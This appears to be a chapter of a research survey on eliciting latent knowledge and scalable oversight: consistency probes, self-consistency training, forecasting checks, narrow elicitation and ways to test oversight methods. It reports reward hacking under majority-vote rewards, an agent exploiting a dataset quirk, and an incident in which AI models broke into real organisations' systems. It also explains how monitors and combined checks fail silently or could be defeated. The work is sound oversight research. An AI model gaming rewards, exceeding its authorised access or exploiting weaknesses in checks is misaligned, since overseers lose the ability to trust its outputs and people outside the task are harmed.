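A CCS probe can learn "Banana" even though both versions of a question end with the same word and the probe has to give them opposite answers. In a comment on a post about the paper, one of the researchers explained that the model also seems to represent a combination of the two features, such as "positive and Banana, or negative and Shed". This combination is true of one version and false of the other, so a probe can use it. In Alice's case, the combination is whether the answer matches hers. The paper acknowledges that the probe might detect only this match between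 two words, not anything the model represents as Alice's belief.

A subtler test gave Alice a habit instead of an explicit opinion. She identified the topics of texts correctly unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The two other methods mostly gave the right answers. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions was less affected. Its probes were accurate despite Alice's habit, and the researchers had to repeat her explicit opinion several times to get a clear effect.

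In the post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues estimate a probability of over 95% that CCS won't directly help with alignment, and about 70% that unsupervised consistency methods in general won't. Their main worry is that a model needs to represent the beliefs of many people and groups to predict what they write, and each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Burns had hoped that only a few features would pass the test, so researchers could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that so few would pass, or that anyone could recognise the right one.

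They have little direct evidence for this worry. They looked for cases in which CCS found the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but mostly got inaccurate and inconsistent probes. They would be more optimistic if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the characters it imitates.

### More realistic distractions

Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including bootstrapping and probes trained on easy labelled cases. In one task, the model was given two solutions to a school mathematics problem and had to identify the correct one. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points,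 and changing its tense mostly by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model, but they did not measure salience separately.

They found a similar problem in unaltered data. In one test, they explicitly asked in the prompt whether statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, but every method except one kind of ensemble produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another, they asked whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit, and every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better. For the code reviewer, the equivalent would be consistent labels that sorted programs by how tidy they looked.

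A second test involved spotting malicious sequences of ten computer commands. In practice, most of the sequences available for training would be safe, so the researchers made the training set 50%, 99% or 100% safe. A mostly safe training set is a problem for CCS, which subtracts averages before training. If the right answer is always "No", every "Yes" version is false, and subtracting their average may remove the information the probe needs.

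When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, so the mix of commands didn't affect it. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

Imbalance was only one cause of the poor performance. According to a summary by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, performance was already low on balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length. The effect of imbalance also varied by task. On mathematics, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when all of them were incorrect, which surprised the researchers.

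The dataset has a flaw that could have made the task easier. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a detector could score well partly by recognising which model wrote the commands. The unsupervised probes had another advantage, because the researchers used the correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

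The researchers tried combining methods. They trained one probe both to satisfy the CCS loss and to fit labelled easy cases. They also pooled the scores of 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or its accuracy on easy cases. No combination was reliable across the tests. Pooling PCA probes, for example, avoided the confusion with political leaning but not with toxicity. The researchers didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, so the results are weaker evidence about those.

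### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

CCS searches a fixed model for consistent answers. Developers can also train a model to become more consistent, which makes the problem worse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and used reinforcement learning with this reward:

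reward = 1 if the solution's answer matches the majority answer, and 0 otherwise

This worked very well at first. At its best, the model's average accuracy on competition problems outside the training set was about double its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers.

The third set had about 17,000 harder problems. When the model trained on these, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement between the solutions suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because 32 identical answers always match the majority. Training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

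*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions. After 846 steps of training on majority votes, a model answered "0" when asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, and again when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. It received full reward both times. Its working contained the correct answers, 68.4 grams and a formula for the speed, but training on agreement had taught it to discard them.

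A model can also become confidently wrong without giving the same answer to everything. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is right. The model that was right 40% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time would end up always wrong, but it would become always right on a question where the percentages were reversed. This explains the early gains, because a capable model's most likely answer is right on many questions, and making the model more certain of those answers raises its average accuracy. But the reward never corrects its answers to the questions it usually gets wrong.

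Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Stopping early* worked when they tracked accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of the training set was enough.
- *Fixing the labels in advance*, using majority answers from the original model, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing what the majority answer was.
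- *Training on the easiest third of the problems* prevented the collapse over three passes through the data. Choosing the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most often worked and required no correct answers.

The last two remedies suggest that the original model's agreement contained useful information about which answers were right. The agreement became misleading once the model could earn reward by increasing it.

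Later methods are designed to keep the benefit without the collapse. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), one also rewards agreement across related questions and takes its labels from a slowly changing copy of the model. Another checks whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

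### More consistent forecasters are often more accurate

There is good evidence that consistency can indicate accuracy in models not trained to be consistent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters based on eight language models, using 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 generated from news articles. The events had all been decided after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score.

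They measured a contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For forecasts p for an event and q for its opposite, the formula is

guaranteed profit = −2 log(√[p(1 − q)] + √[(1 − p)q])

The profit is zero for forecasts of 60% and 40%, but about 0.02 for forecasts of 10% and 80%. That is twice the level at which the researchers counted a check as failed.

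The table gives the correlation between these contradictions and the Brier score for some of the ten checks. A positive number means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Prediction websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chance of both A and B fits their separate chances | 0.68 | 0.54 |
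| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The chance of A or B fits their separate chances | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation exists because better models are better at both tasks. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 on the first set of questions and 0.38 on the second. The check on conditional probabilities predicted Brier scores much better than general ability did. The sample of forecasters was small, though, and Paleka and colleagues caution that future models may not follow the same pattern.

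Some checks are also harder than others to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording. It fails the conditional check, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. To pass that check across many questions, a forecaster needs some idea of how events depend on one another, which also helps it forecast them.

Forcing a forecaster to be consistent didn't bring the same benefit. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions between related questions, sometimes repeating the process up to four times. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

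Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started with forecasts from a GPT-5.1 system that could search the news. When they asked a language model to reconcile the forecasts for related questions, the forecasts became perfectly consistent, but their Brier score got 4% worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the score by 2.8%. For their own method, they trained a smaller model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. This removed most of the contradictions and improved the score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the reasoning.

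Training for the best version also used the real outcomes of past events, so this isn't evidence that consistency can replace ground truth. But the reasoning clearly mattered. When two forecasts conflict, a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which one to change, but may be able to tell from the facts behind them.

### When consistency is informative

Consistency checks are more informative when the model hasn't been trained to pass them, so an overseer would do well to keep some checks out of training. Asking related questions in separate conversations also helps, because the model can't adjust each answer to match the last.

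It also helps to compare sources that make different mistakes. Agreement between two models from different developers is better evidence than agreement between two answers from the same model, although Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models are becoming more alike.

Consistency may be most useful for connecting a question nobody can check to others that somebody can. Suppose a model falsely reports that a program is sound, and that running the program would settle 50 questions about its behaviour. To stay consistent with its report, the model has to answer 10 of them falsely. A reviewer who picks three of the 50 at random and checks them by running the program has about a 50% chance of catching a false answer. Checking ten raises the chance to about 92%. If the model answers those 10 questions truthfully instead, it contradicts its report, which the reviewer may notice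 without running anything.

This only works if the falsehood affects something the reviewer can check. If a flaw appears only in conditions the reviewer can't reproduce, the model could answer all 50 questions truthfully and still be wrong about the program. So the questions need to cover the situations where a false answer would matter, and choosing them takes some knowledge of how the program could fail.

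## Do these methods reach value judgments and long-term plans?

A reviewer can run a program to find out whether it crashes, but that won't show whether what it does is fair or whether people will be glad in ten years that they used it.

Suppose the code model writes a program that decides the order in which a hospital's emergency department treats patients. The hospital might ask the model four kinds of question about the program.

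| Question | Could the model have an answer? | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden present fact: does the program crash when nobody is waiting? | Yes, it may have worked this out from the code | Yes, by running the program |
| A person's preference: would the director rather shorten the average wait or the longest one? | Yes, as a prediction about her | Mostly, by asking her |
| What is right: should a very sick new arrival go ahead of someone who has waited nine hours? | Philosophers disagree about whether there is an answer to have | No observation would settle it |
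| A long-term result: will the program save lives over the next ten years? | Only a forecast | Partly, in ten years |

If the model gives a 70% chance that deaths will fall, and they rise, the forecast may still have been good. To judge it, the hospital would need the results of many similar forecasts, each of which takes ten years to check. The hospital also can't observe what would have happened over the same ten years without the program. An honest forecast is still useful, and if the model internally predicts that deaths will rise but reports that they will fall, a probe might in principle reveal this.

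When the question is what the director prefers, imitating the overseer is no longer a fault, because the hospital wants the answer that she would give. But she may favour the shorter average wait only because she hasn't noticed that it leaves a few patients waiting 14 hours. An overseer simulator predicts the answer she would give today. An honest answer about what she would prefer if she knew about those patients has to use information that the model has and she doesn't. The hospital can check that answer by telling her about them, provided that she can follow the explanation.

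### What an honest moral answer would be

On a moral question, what honesty requires of a model depends on what could make an answer true.

On one view, moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks, and a capable model could work out which are true, as it works out that a program crashes. Its honest answer is then the moral claim it considers most probable. But its training may not have required it to work this out. ARC's predictor had to represent the rigged camera because the rigging affects the footage. People's moral opinions affect the text that a language model learns to predict, but it is much less clear that moral facts do. A defender of moral facts can reply that people's moral opinions respond at least partly to those facts, as their opinions about physics respond to physical facts. Even so, a probe for moral truth would need labelled cases in which the truth differs from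 what thoughtful people believe, and nobody could label those cases with confidence.

On another view, a model can only report what people think. To answer honestly, it then has to specify which people, for example by saying that 62% of the hospital's patients would put the sicker person first. A survey could check this. But the hospital asked what it should do, and it can't learn that from a percentage unless it has already decided to follow the majority of its patients.

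Alternatively, people may construct moral answers by reflecting, so that the right answer is whatever they would conclude after thinking carefully. An honest model would then give its best prediction of that conclusion. This stretches the idea of latent knowledge, because the conclusion may not exist yet in anyone's mind or in the model's activations. The model might have to work through the reflection to find the conclusion.

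### Making principles and judgments fit

The best-known account of such reflection is *reflective equilibrium*, which the philosopher John Rawls introduced in 1971. Suppose the director holds the principle that the sickest patient always goes first. She also judges that a man with a broken wrist shouldn't have to wait 19 hours just because slightly sicker people keep arriving. These conflict, so she might add a limit on waiting to her principle, or decide that the long wait is acceptable after all. Either change may conflict with something else she believes, so she keeps revising until her principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together, without treating either as fixed.

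Consistency among a reviewer's beliefs can be a better test of value judgments than of code. A program can crash even if the reviewer's beliefs about it are consistent. But if people construct moral answers by reflecting, there is no separate moral fact that a fully reflective view could miss. Someone who does believe in separate moral facts may still have no better way to look for them than reflection.

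Qiu and colleagues connect this to training without labels, and treat reflective equilibrium as a possible end point of a search for coherent answers. Internal coherence maximization looks similar, since it revises labels until each can be predicted from the rest. But it starts from random labels, while the director starts from judgments she has thought about, and nothing in the method ties its result to her values or any other particular person's.

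Philosophers also disagree about which beliefs can support which. If the director's principle rests on her judgment about the man with the broken wrist, and that judgment rests on the principle, the reasoning is circular. Some philosophers therefore think each belief should be supported only by beliefs that come before it. Qiu and colleagues' measure of coherence has this form, so the worry about circularity applies more directly to internal coherence maximization than to their measure.

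A more serious objection is that incompatible value systems can each be consistent. One hospital committee might decide to treat the sickest patients first, and another to treat patients in order of arrival. Each could remove every contradiction from its rules, and they would still treat different patients first. A supporter of reflective equilibrium could accept this and say that the right answer differs from one group to another, but then somebody has to choose whose reflection counts.

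Between two consistent moral systems, coherence optimization would pick the one to which the pretrained model assigns a higher probability based on its training text, just as it picked mayonnaise for both burgers and fries. This favours conventional answers, but being conventional is little evidence that an answer is right. The method would also fail to recover a person's unusual values, as it did with the imaginary reader who liked poems about the sun.

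The objection would matter less if nearly everyone reached the same conclusions after careful reflection. Qiu and colleagues cite simulations that test whether people's equilibria converge, but note that the formal work has used highly simplistic sets of beliefs, usually with no learning.

### Confidence on political claims

A method that can't settle a moral question could at least indicate that the question has no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with political statements typical of liberals or conservatives. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the statements so that none could be objectively right or wrong. One claims that the right to bear arms should count as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They wanted a method to give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political claims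 scores in between.

They measured this with *relative confidence*:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

G stands for the scores on mathematics and P for the scores on political claims. Var is the variance of a set of scores, and μ is their average. A confident method gives true and false statements scores near opposite ends of the scale, so a large variance indicates confidence.

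Suppose the two sets of scores have the same average, and the mathematics scores have a variance of 4. If the political scores also have a variance of 4, relative confidence is 2/(2 + 2) = 50%. If the political scores cluster in the middle with a variance of 0.25, relative confidence rises to 2/(2 + 0.125), or about 94%.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the averages were equal, 60% would mean that the political scores had two-thirds of the variance of the mathematics scores. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods were about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics.

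This is probably right for some methods, but relative confidence also falls when a method gives the two kinds of statement different average scores. In the example with tightly clustered political scores, moving the averages 4 apart lowers relative confidence from 94% to 33%, although the method is no more confident about politics than before. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some methods sorted the statements by the dataset they came from, and show that contrast-consistent search did so. Bootstrapping is a clearer example of overconfidence, because it judged the mathematics well but still gave the political claims widely spread scores.

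The test also assumes that a model should withhold judgment on political claims. Someone who believes in moral facts could argue that a model might be right to be confident about some of these claims. But an overseer who cannot check a score labelled "true" has good reason to prefer a cautious score.

Canavan and colleagues were partly concerned with conceptual research, where a question may be too vague to answer or the model may lack the necessary information. Political claims are an imperfect substitute for such questions, because a research question may have a right answer even if today's models can't find it. But the danger for the overseer is much the same. If a method assigns as much confidence to a guess as to an answer the model has worked out, a research team could spend months building on the guess.

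### Asking only for plain facts

Christiano and colleagues propose *narrow elicitation*, which avoids asking a model which plans are good. People ask only questions that already make sense to them and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened, such as whether the people in the predicted footage are alive and unharmed, or whether the camera is showing what is really there. If an AI keeps people safe and leaves them room to become wiser, they can decide later what they want. The AI doesn't have to get borderline cases right, because once it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong.

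The overseer mainly needs to know why the future looks fine. The footage may look normal because people went about their lives and a working camera recorded them. Or it may look normal only because someone put a moving picture in front of the camera, hired actors, or filled people's brains with tiny machines that control their neurons. An honest reporter has to reject the ordinary explanation when it is false, but it doesn't have to explain the trick. For example, if Bob names Paris as the capital of France because a machine in his head selected the word, the reporter must not say he gave that answer because he learned it at school.

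To choose between plans, the AI would use these answers as follows:

1. It predicts what would happen to a person over the next 24 hours under each plan. In one version of tomorrow she is safe and fed, and in another she has missed a meal.
2. She questions the AI about these possible future selves and chooses the one she would most trust to make decisions. She may also choose somebody else.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would choose, then whom the next would choose, and repeats this many times.
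4. It takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

The first person only has to judge a single day. Someone much later in the chain may have had years to learn, and might be able to judge questions nobody understands today, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value. The proposal therefore leaves moral reflection to people and asks the AI to predict it.

No AI could predict the chain in detail. Christiano and colleagues expect that the AI need only keep people safe and gain "flexible influence" for them to use once they know what they want. The AI would need to look that far ahead only if it were competing with an AI that sought power for itself. This part of the proposal is uncomfortable because an AI gathering influence for people may look much like one gathering it for itself. Narrow questions concern what happens to people, not what the AI is trying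 to do, so an overseer could tell the two apart only by their predicted consequences.

### Manipulation that leaves no trace

Looking one day ahead won't expose manipulation that takes years to have an effect. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, a woman decides to devote her life to making paperclips. She never notices anything wrong, and narrow elicitation gives her no warning, because it can't distinguish ordinary chance from a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand.

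Their remedy assumes that such manipulation is rare unless someone aims for it. Suppose she could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements and has no preference among them. In 999 of the resulting futures she thinks filling the world with paperclips is a bad idea, and in one she loves the idea. If the AI judges the outcome by averaging the opinions of all 1,000 versions of her, the manipulated one has almost no influence, even if nobody finds out how the advertisement worked.

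The AI would have to predict futures that won't happen, including what other manipulators might have done. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether an honest reporter could answer such questions. The average can also be misleading, as in another of their examples, where people stay sane only in a certain kind of atmosphere and very slowly go mad in most others. Averaging over atmospheres would favour the conclusions people reach when mad. Christiano and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving more weight to conditions like those in which people have always lived.

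The same average could discard a rare insight. If only one of the 1,000 futures includes an argument that would change the woman's mind for good reasons, her new view looks as exceptional as the love of paperclips. Giving more weight to familiar conditions doesn't help, since she might come across either the argument or the advertisement on an ordinary day.

An AI might also find it easier to make future people happy with its work than to do the work well. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues propose having the people in one possible future judge a different one, so that manipulating the people in a future can't improve that future's score. They think the basic idea can probably work, but expect other serious complications.

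### Futures that ordinary concepts don't fit

Even if a model's ontology matches ours today, a long-term plan could change the world so much that our concepts no longer fit it. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that no set of objective questions can teach a model how to extend human concepts to such a world. When people meet something new enough, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on their values, which training on objective questions leaves out by design.

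In an example from the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), a robotic surgeon finds a way to turn a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog's organs are all healthy, but its molecules are reversed too, so it can't live on any food on Earth and will starve. An owner who has never heard of this problem asks only whether the dog will be healthy. By contrast, rotating a dog does it no harm, and mirroring a diamond takes away nothing its owner cares about. A system would seemingly need to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds to know which changes call for a warning.

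One reply is that a planner can choose plans with clearly good outcomes and avoid the rest, so it doesn't have to classify every strange case. Christiano and colleagues also rely on this. It works if the system recognises the mirrored dog as a doubtful case, but ordinary examples of healthy dogs may give it no reason to. Under the delegation scheme, the owner's later selves would see the dog starving and wish the AI had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to account for such regrets in advance, although they expect this to make the scheme considerably more complex.

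*Implications* also considers a reporter that is guaranteed never to wrongly answer "yes" and always to handle at least one case beyond its training labels. Developers could add that case to the labels, retrain the reporter, and repeat the process until it covered every case, including those that depend on values nobody had given it. The write-up treats this result as a reason to doubt that both guarantees are possible, but doesn't prove that they aren't. Several commenters thought the mistake was to treat the reporter's own answers as if they were as good as the original labels. A reporter that became less confident as it moved away from those labels would avoid the problem, but it would also be less useful for judging the strangest futures.

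### Errors over many steps

The chain of delegates has a similar weakness. Suppose each daily choice has a 99.9% chance of preserving what matters in the person's judgment, and nobody corrects the failures. The chance that the chain is still sound is about 69% after a year (0.999³⁶⁵) and less than 3% after ten years.

Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could send the process off course. They answer that people already run this risk, since the choices people make each day affect who will make them tomorrow, and that people can be as cautious with an AI as they would be without one. Later delegates may also notice and correct some mistakes, which would make the figures above too pessimistic.

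The comparison with ordinary life leaves out the AI's search. People don't normally choose tomorrow's self by picking the best-looking of thousands of candidates. If the woman slightly overrates people who agree with her, a search for her favourite successor will tend to find one who agrees with her far too much. The next search then starts from that successor's judgment, so the process would repeat at every link in the chain. Optimising against a reward model exploits its errors in much the same way.

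### When the predictor stops keeping track

Narrow elicitation also assumes that a perfectly honest reporter would get the plain facts right. *Is ELK enough?* (Shimi, 2022), which describes joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, challenges this with another plan for the diamond vault. The AI feeds every sensor the data it would have recorded if the AI had done nothing, and never stops, so the real diamond no longer affects the footage. An efficient predictor might stop tracking the real diamond and reuse the same variable for the diamond in the fake footage. When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, a direct translator would read that variable and answer "yes", even if a thief had taken the real one.

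The overseer could ask instead whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, since the predictor's shortcut depends on this information. But suppose the plan creates a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can predict that the footage will look normal but not what this AI will do, just as you can predict that a chess champion will beat you but not which moves the champion will make. The predictor might then have no record of any tampering, and the overseer would have to ask whether the plan creates an AI capable of it. Shimi doesn't claim that such predictors are likely, but worries that somebody will have to think of another question for each new case.

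A commenter objected that an AI can't use information it doesn't have, so it couldn't carry out a theft that it wasn't tracking. Shimi replied that the predictor and the planner may be separate systems, so the planner could prepare the theft without the predictor having any information about it. The commenter then described a single network whose predictor, planner and reporter share most of their computation, so that the reporter can use the planner's information. Shimi agreed that the examples wouldn't apply to such a network, and concluded that they show a difficulty for overseers who have no access to the planner.

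Another participant asked why a planner would choose a secretly bad plan if it selects plans by the reporter's verdict. The answer was that the planner knows how and why it came up with a plan, and the predictor doesn't. Similarly, a reader may be unable to tell from an essay's text that it was copied, though the person who copied it knows.

The longer a plan runs, the more time there is for a predictor to stop estimating the outcomes that matter. Suppose the hospital trains a predictor to forecast its recorded death rate over ten years, and a plan would change how staff record deaths after the third year. From then on, the predictor could forecast the records perfectly without estimating how many patients had died. An honest reporter could then reveal nothing about those deaths unless it could also read the system that chose the plan.

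## How to test a method when the right answers are unknown

The hospital would need ten years to find out whether its forecast was right, and some questions are never answered. Developers want probes, consistency checks and weak-to-strong training for questions like these, but researchers can score these methods only on questions whose answers are already known or soon will be.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs have a serious flaw that the code reviewer can't find. A good probe flags 45 of the 50, and a poor one flags 5. The company can check the programs that the probe flags, and may even confirm that every flag is right, but it has no list of the flaws that the probe missed. With the poor probe, it would probably conclude that few of its programs had serious flaws. This is a *silent failure*, meaning that the overseer gets no sign that the method has failed.

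Canavan and colleagues warn of such failures in methods that use no labels. In their example, a developer wants to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice, and a poor method might look fine until it failed catastrophically. They add that a method could do well even on their own, harder datasets and still fail on a real task, which might pose a problem nobody had foreseen.

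Audits of finished models have already run into a similar problem. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without attacking something outside the exercise. Those tests cover a known failure, and Anthropic still finds it hard to identify a model's most worrying behaviour before release.

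Known answers can also help a method unintentionally. Burns and colleagues scored their student models against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they excluded GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks from this process. Canavan and colleagues chose to probe the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on ordinary mathematics problems. An overseer without answers would have to make such choices without this information.

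### A weak model in place of a person

Researchers can put a small model in the overseer's place, as Burns and colleagues did. This works for any task with known answers and any pair of models, and it is fast because it needs no human labelers. But Burns and colleagues concede that the setup differs from real oversight by people in two ways.

Language models learn to predict people's judgments in pretraining, but not a small model's labels. Student models trained on a small model's labels therefore probably copy fewer mistakes than they would with human supervisors, which makes the results of these experiments look too good.

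The results also look too good because the strong model had probably seen people answer similar questions during pretraining. A model that knew more than any person would have knowledge that no text had stated, perhaps picked up through reinforcement learning, and that knowledge could be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment suggests, however, that the method doesn't depend entirely on having seen such answers.

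Exposure to the answers could also distort comparisons between methods. Burns and colleagues suspect that this exposure helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting works best when the model predicts that such a question and answer would appear in ordinary text. If so, researchers who use today's tests to choose between the two may choose the wrong one for later models.

A third difference may work in the opposite direction. The small model only supplies labels, while a person could question the strong model or use other AI systems to improve their judgment. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, so a performance gap recovered of 0.8 in the laboratory can't be converted into a figure for human overseers.

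A method can also score well against known answers by exploiting a quirk of the dataset. In Anthropic's experiment with AI agents, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Anthropic observes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. This may partly explain why the method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant improvement.

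### Non-experts supervising, with experts holding the answers

In *sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, the model's abilities lie between those of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supervise the model, and the experts then mark the result. In the code reviewer example, beginners might supervise a model that writes programs, while senior engineers keep a list of the flaws.

This removes much of the first difference, since language models' pretraining data includes plenty of text by people who make beginners' mistakes. The second difference remains because the data also includes the experts' knowledge. Passing the test shows that a method worked across a gap between two groups of people, but not whether it would work for a model with more knowledge than the experts.

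If the experts themselves make mistakes that a model can predict, the test again favours an overseer simulator, because a model that reproduces the experts' mistakes scores higher than one that answers correctly.

### Answers that researchers plant

Researchers can also build the hidden knowledge into a model, as they did with the secret words and with the models that answered wrongly for Bob. Safety researchers call a model with a planted flaw a *model organism*. The researchers know what they planted, so they can mark the test without being cleverer than the model.

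If a method can't find planted knowledge, that is a clear warning. Success is harder to interpret because planted knowledge may be unusually easy to find, as it was in the first secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues built.

Planting flaws can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones a check misses. If a company mixes 50 programs with planted flaws into 1,000 others and the check catches 40 of the 50, it may be missing about 20% of the real flaws too. But people can only plant flaws they have thought of, and the dangerous flaws may be ones nobody has thought of.

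### Questions that time will answer

Researchers can grade a forecast without an expert, and the pretraining text can't contain the outcome if the event hasn't happened yet. They don't always have to wait for the outcome, because they can use events decided after the models' training data ended, as Paleka and colleagues did.

Forecasts can show whether a method makes a model's answers more accurate, but they are a slow way to detect dishonesty. Suppose a model privately and correctly assigns a 70% chance to each of many events but reports 60%. On average, its Brier score is only 0.01 worse than if it had reported 70%. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so an overseer would need about 340 independent questions before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

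The model could also do well by repeating what informed people expect, and the test could distinguish this from reporting its own view only if the two differed. Some of the most important questions also never get answered, however long we wait. For example, if a thief swaps the diamond in the vault for a perfect replica, later events might never reveal the theft.

### Are several imperfect checks safer together?

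If every method might fail without anyone noticing, an overseer could use several and accept only the answers that pass them all. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad answers. If their failures are independent, together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If both fail for the same reason, they miss the same answers, so together they still miss 10%.

Most real cases probably lie in between. In the table, each check misses 100 of 1,000 bad answers. All the checks miss some of the same answers for a shared reason, and each misses the rest independently of the others.

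| Bad answers that fool every check | Missed by one check | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 100 | 27 | 21 |
| 50 | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even when only 20 of the 100 misses have a shared cause, a third check brings little improvement, and a tenth would bring almost none. Each added check also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, independently of the others, two checks together reject almost 10% and ten reject 40%.

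The most likely shared cause is that the methods rely on features that are salient in the pretrained model. Despite their apparent differences, weak-to-strong training, bootstrapping and unsupervised probes all tend to find the most prominent feature that fits. Nearly every method that Canavan and colleagues tried on fact-checked statements followed political leaning instead of accuracy. When they mixed mathematics with political claims, bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

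Pooling such methods can strengthen the mistake they share. In one version, Canavan and colleagues added probes to a group one at a time. If a new probe agreed with the group on more than half of the examples, they kept its scores. Otherwise, they reversed them. Suppose the group already follows political leaning, and accuracy is unrelated to leaning. A probe that detects accuracy will agree with the group about half the time, so whether its scores are reversed is close to random. Probes that follow leaning will line up with the group and reinforce its mistake.

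Checks may also make the same mistakes because two probes learned from the same trusted examples, or because one model supplied both the answer and the check. Goel and colleagues found that even models from different developers increasingly make the same mistakes. A model that deliberately interfered with its overseers could try to defeat every check at once. Canavan and colleagues do not test this case.

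An overseer can measure how often two checks miss the same bad answers only by testing them on answers already known to be bad. If no answer gets past both checks in 100 such cases, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as about 3%. Supporting a claim of 1% would take about 300 cases with no joint misses. Even then, the figure applies only to the kinds of bad answers tested, and both checks may miss some other kind. Combining methods is still sensible, particularly when they use different evidence, such as a probe and a program that someone can run. But an overseer shouldn't multiply their error rates without a reason to think the failures are independent.

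### What the laboratories use

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield observed in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that no frontier laboratory is documented as using scalable oversight protocols in production. They made the point in passing, without surveying the laboratories, and laboratories don't publish everything they do.

OpenAI's code reviewer may be a counterexample to the observation by Bodkin and colleagues. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's own code and that by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz presents this as "scalable oversight in practice". If scalable oversight includes an AI system that criticises another's work, the observation is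 too strong, though it may still hold for more elaborate protocols, such as debates between models.

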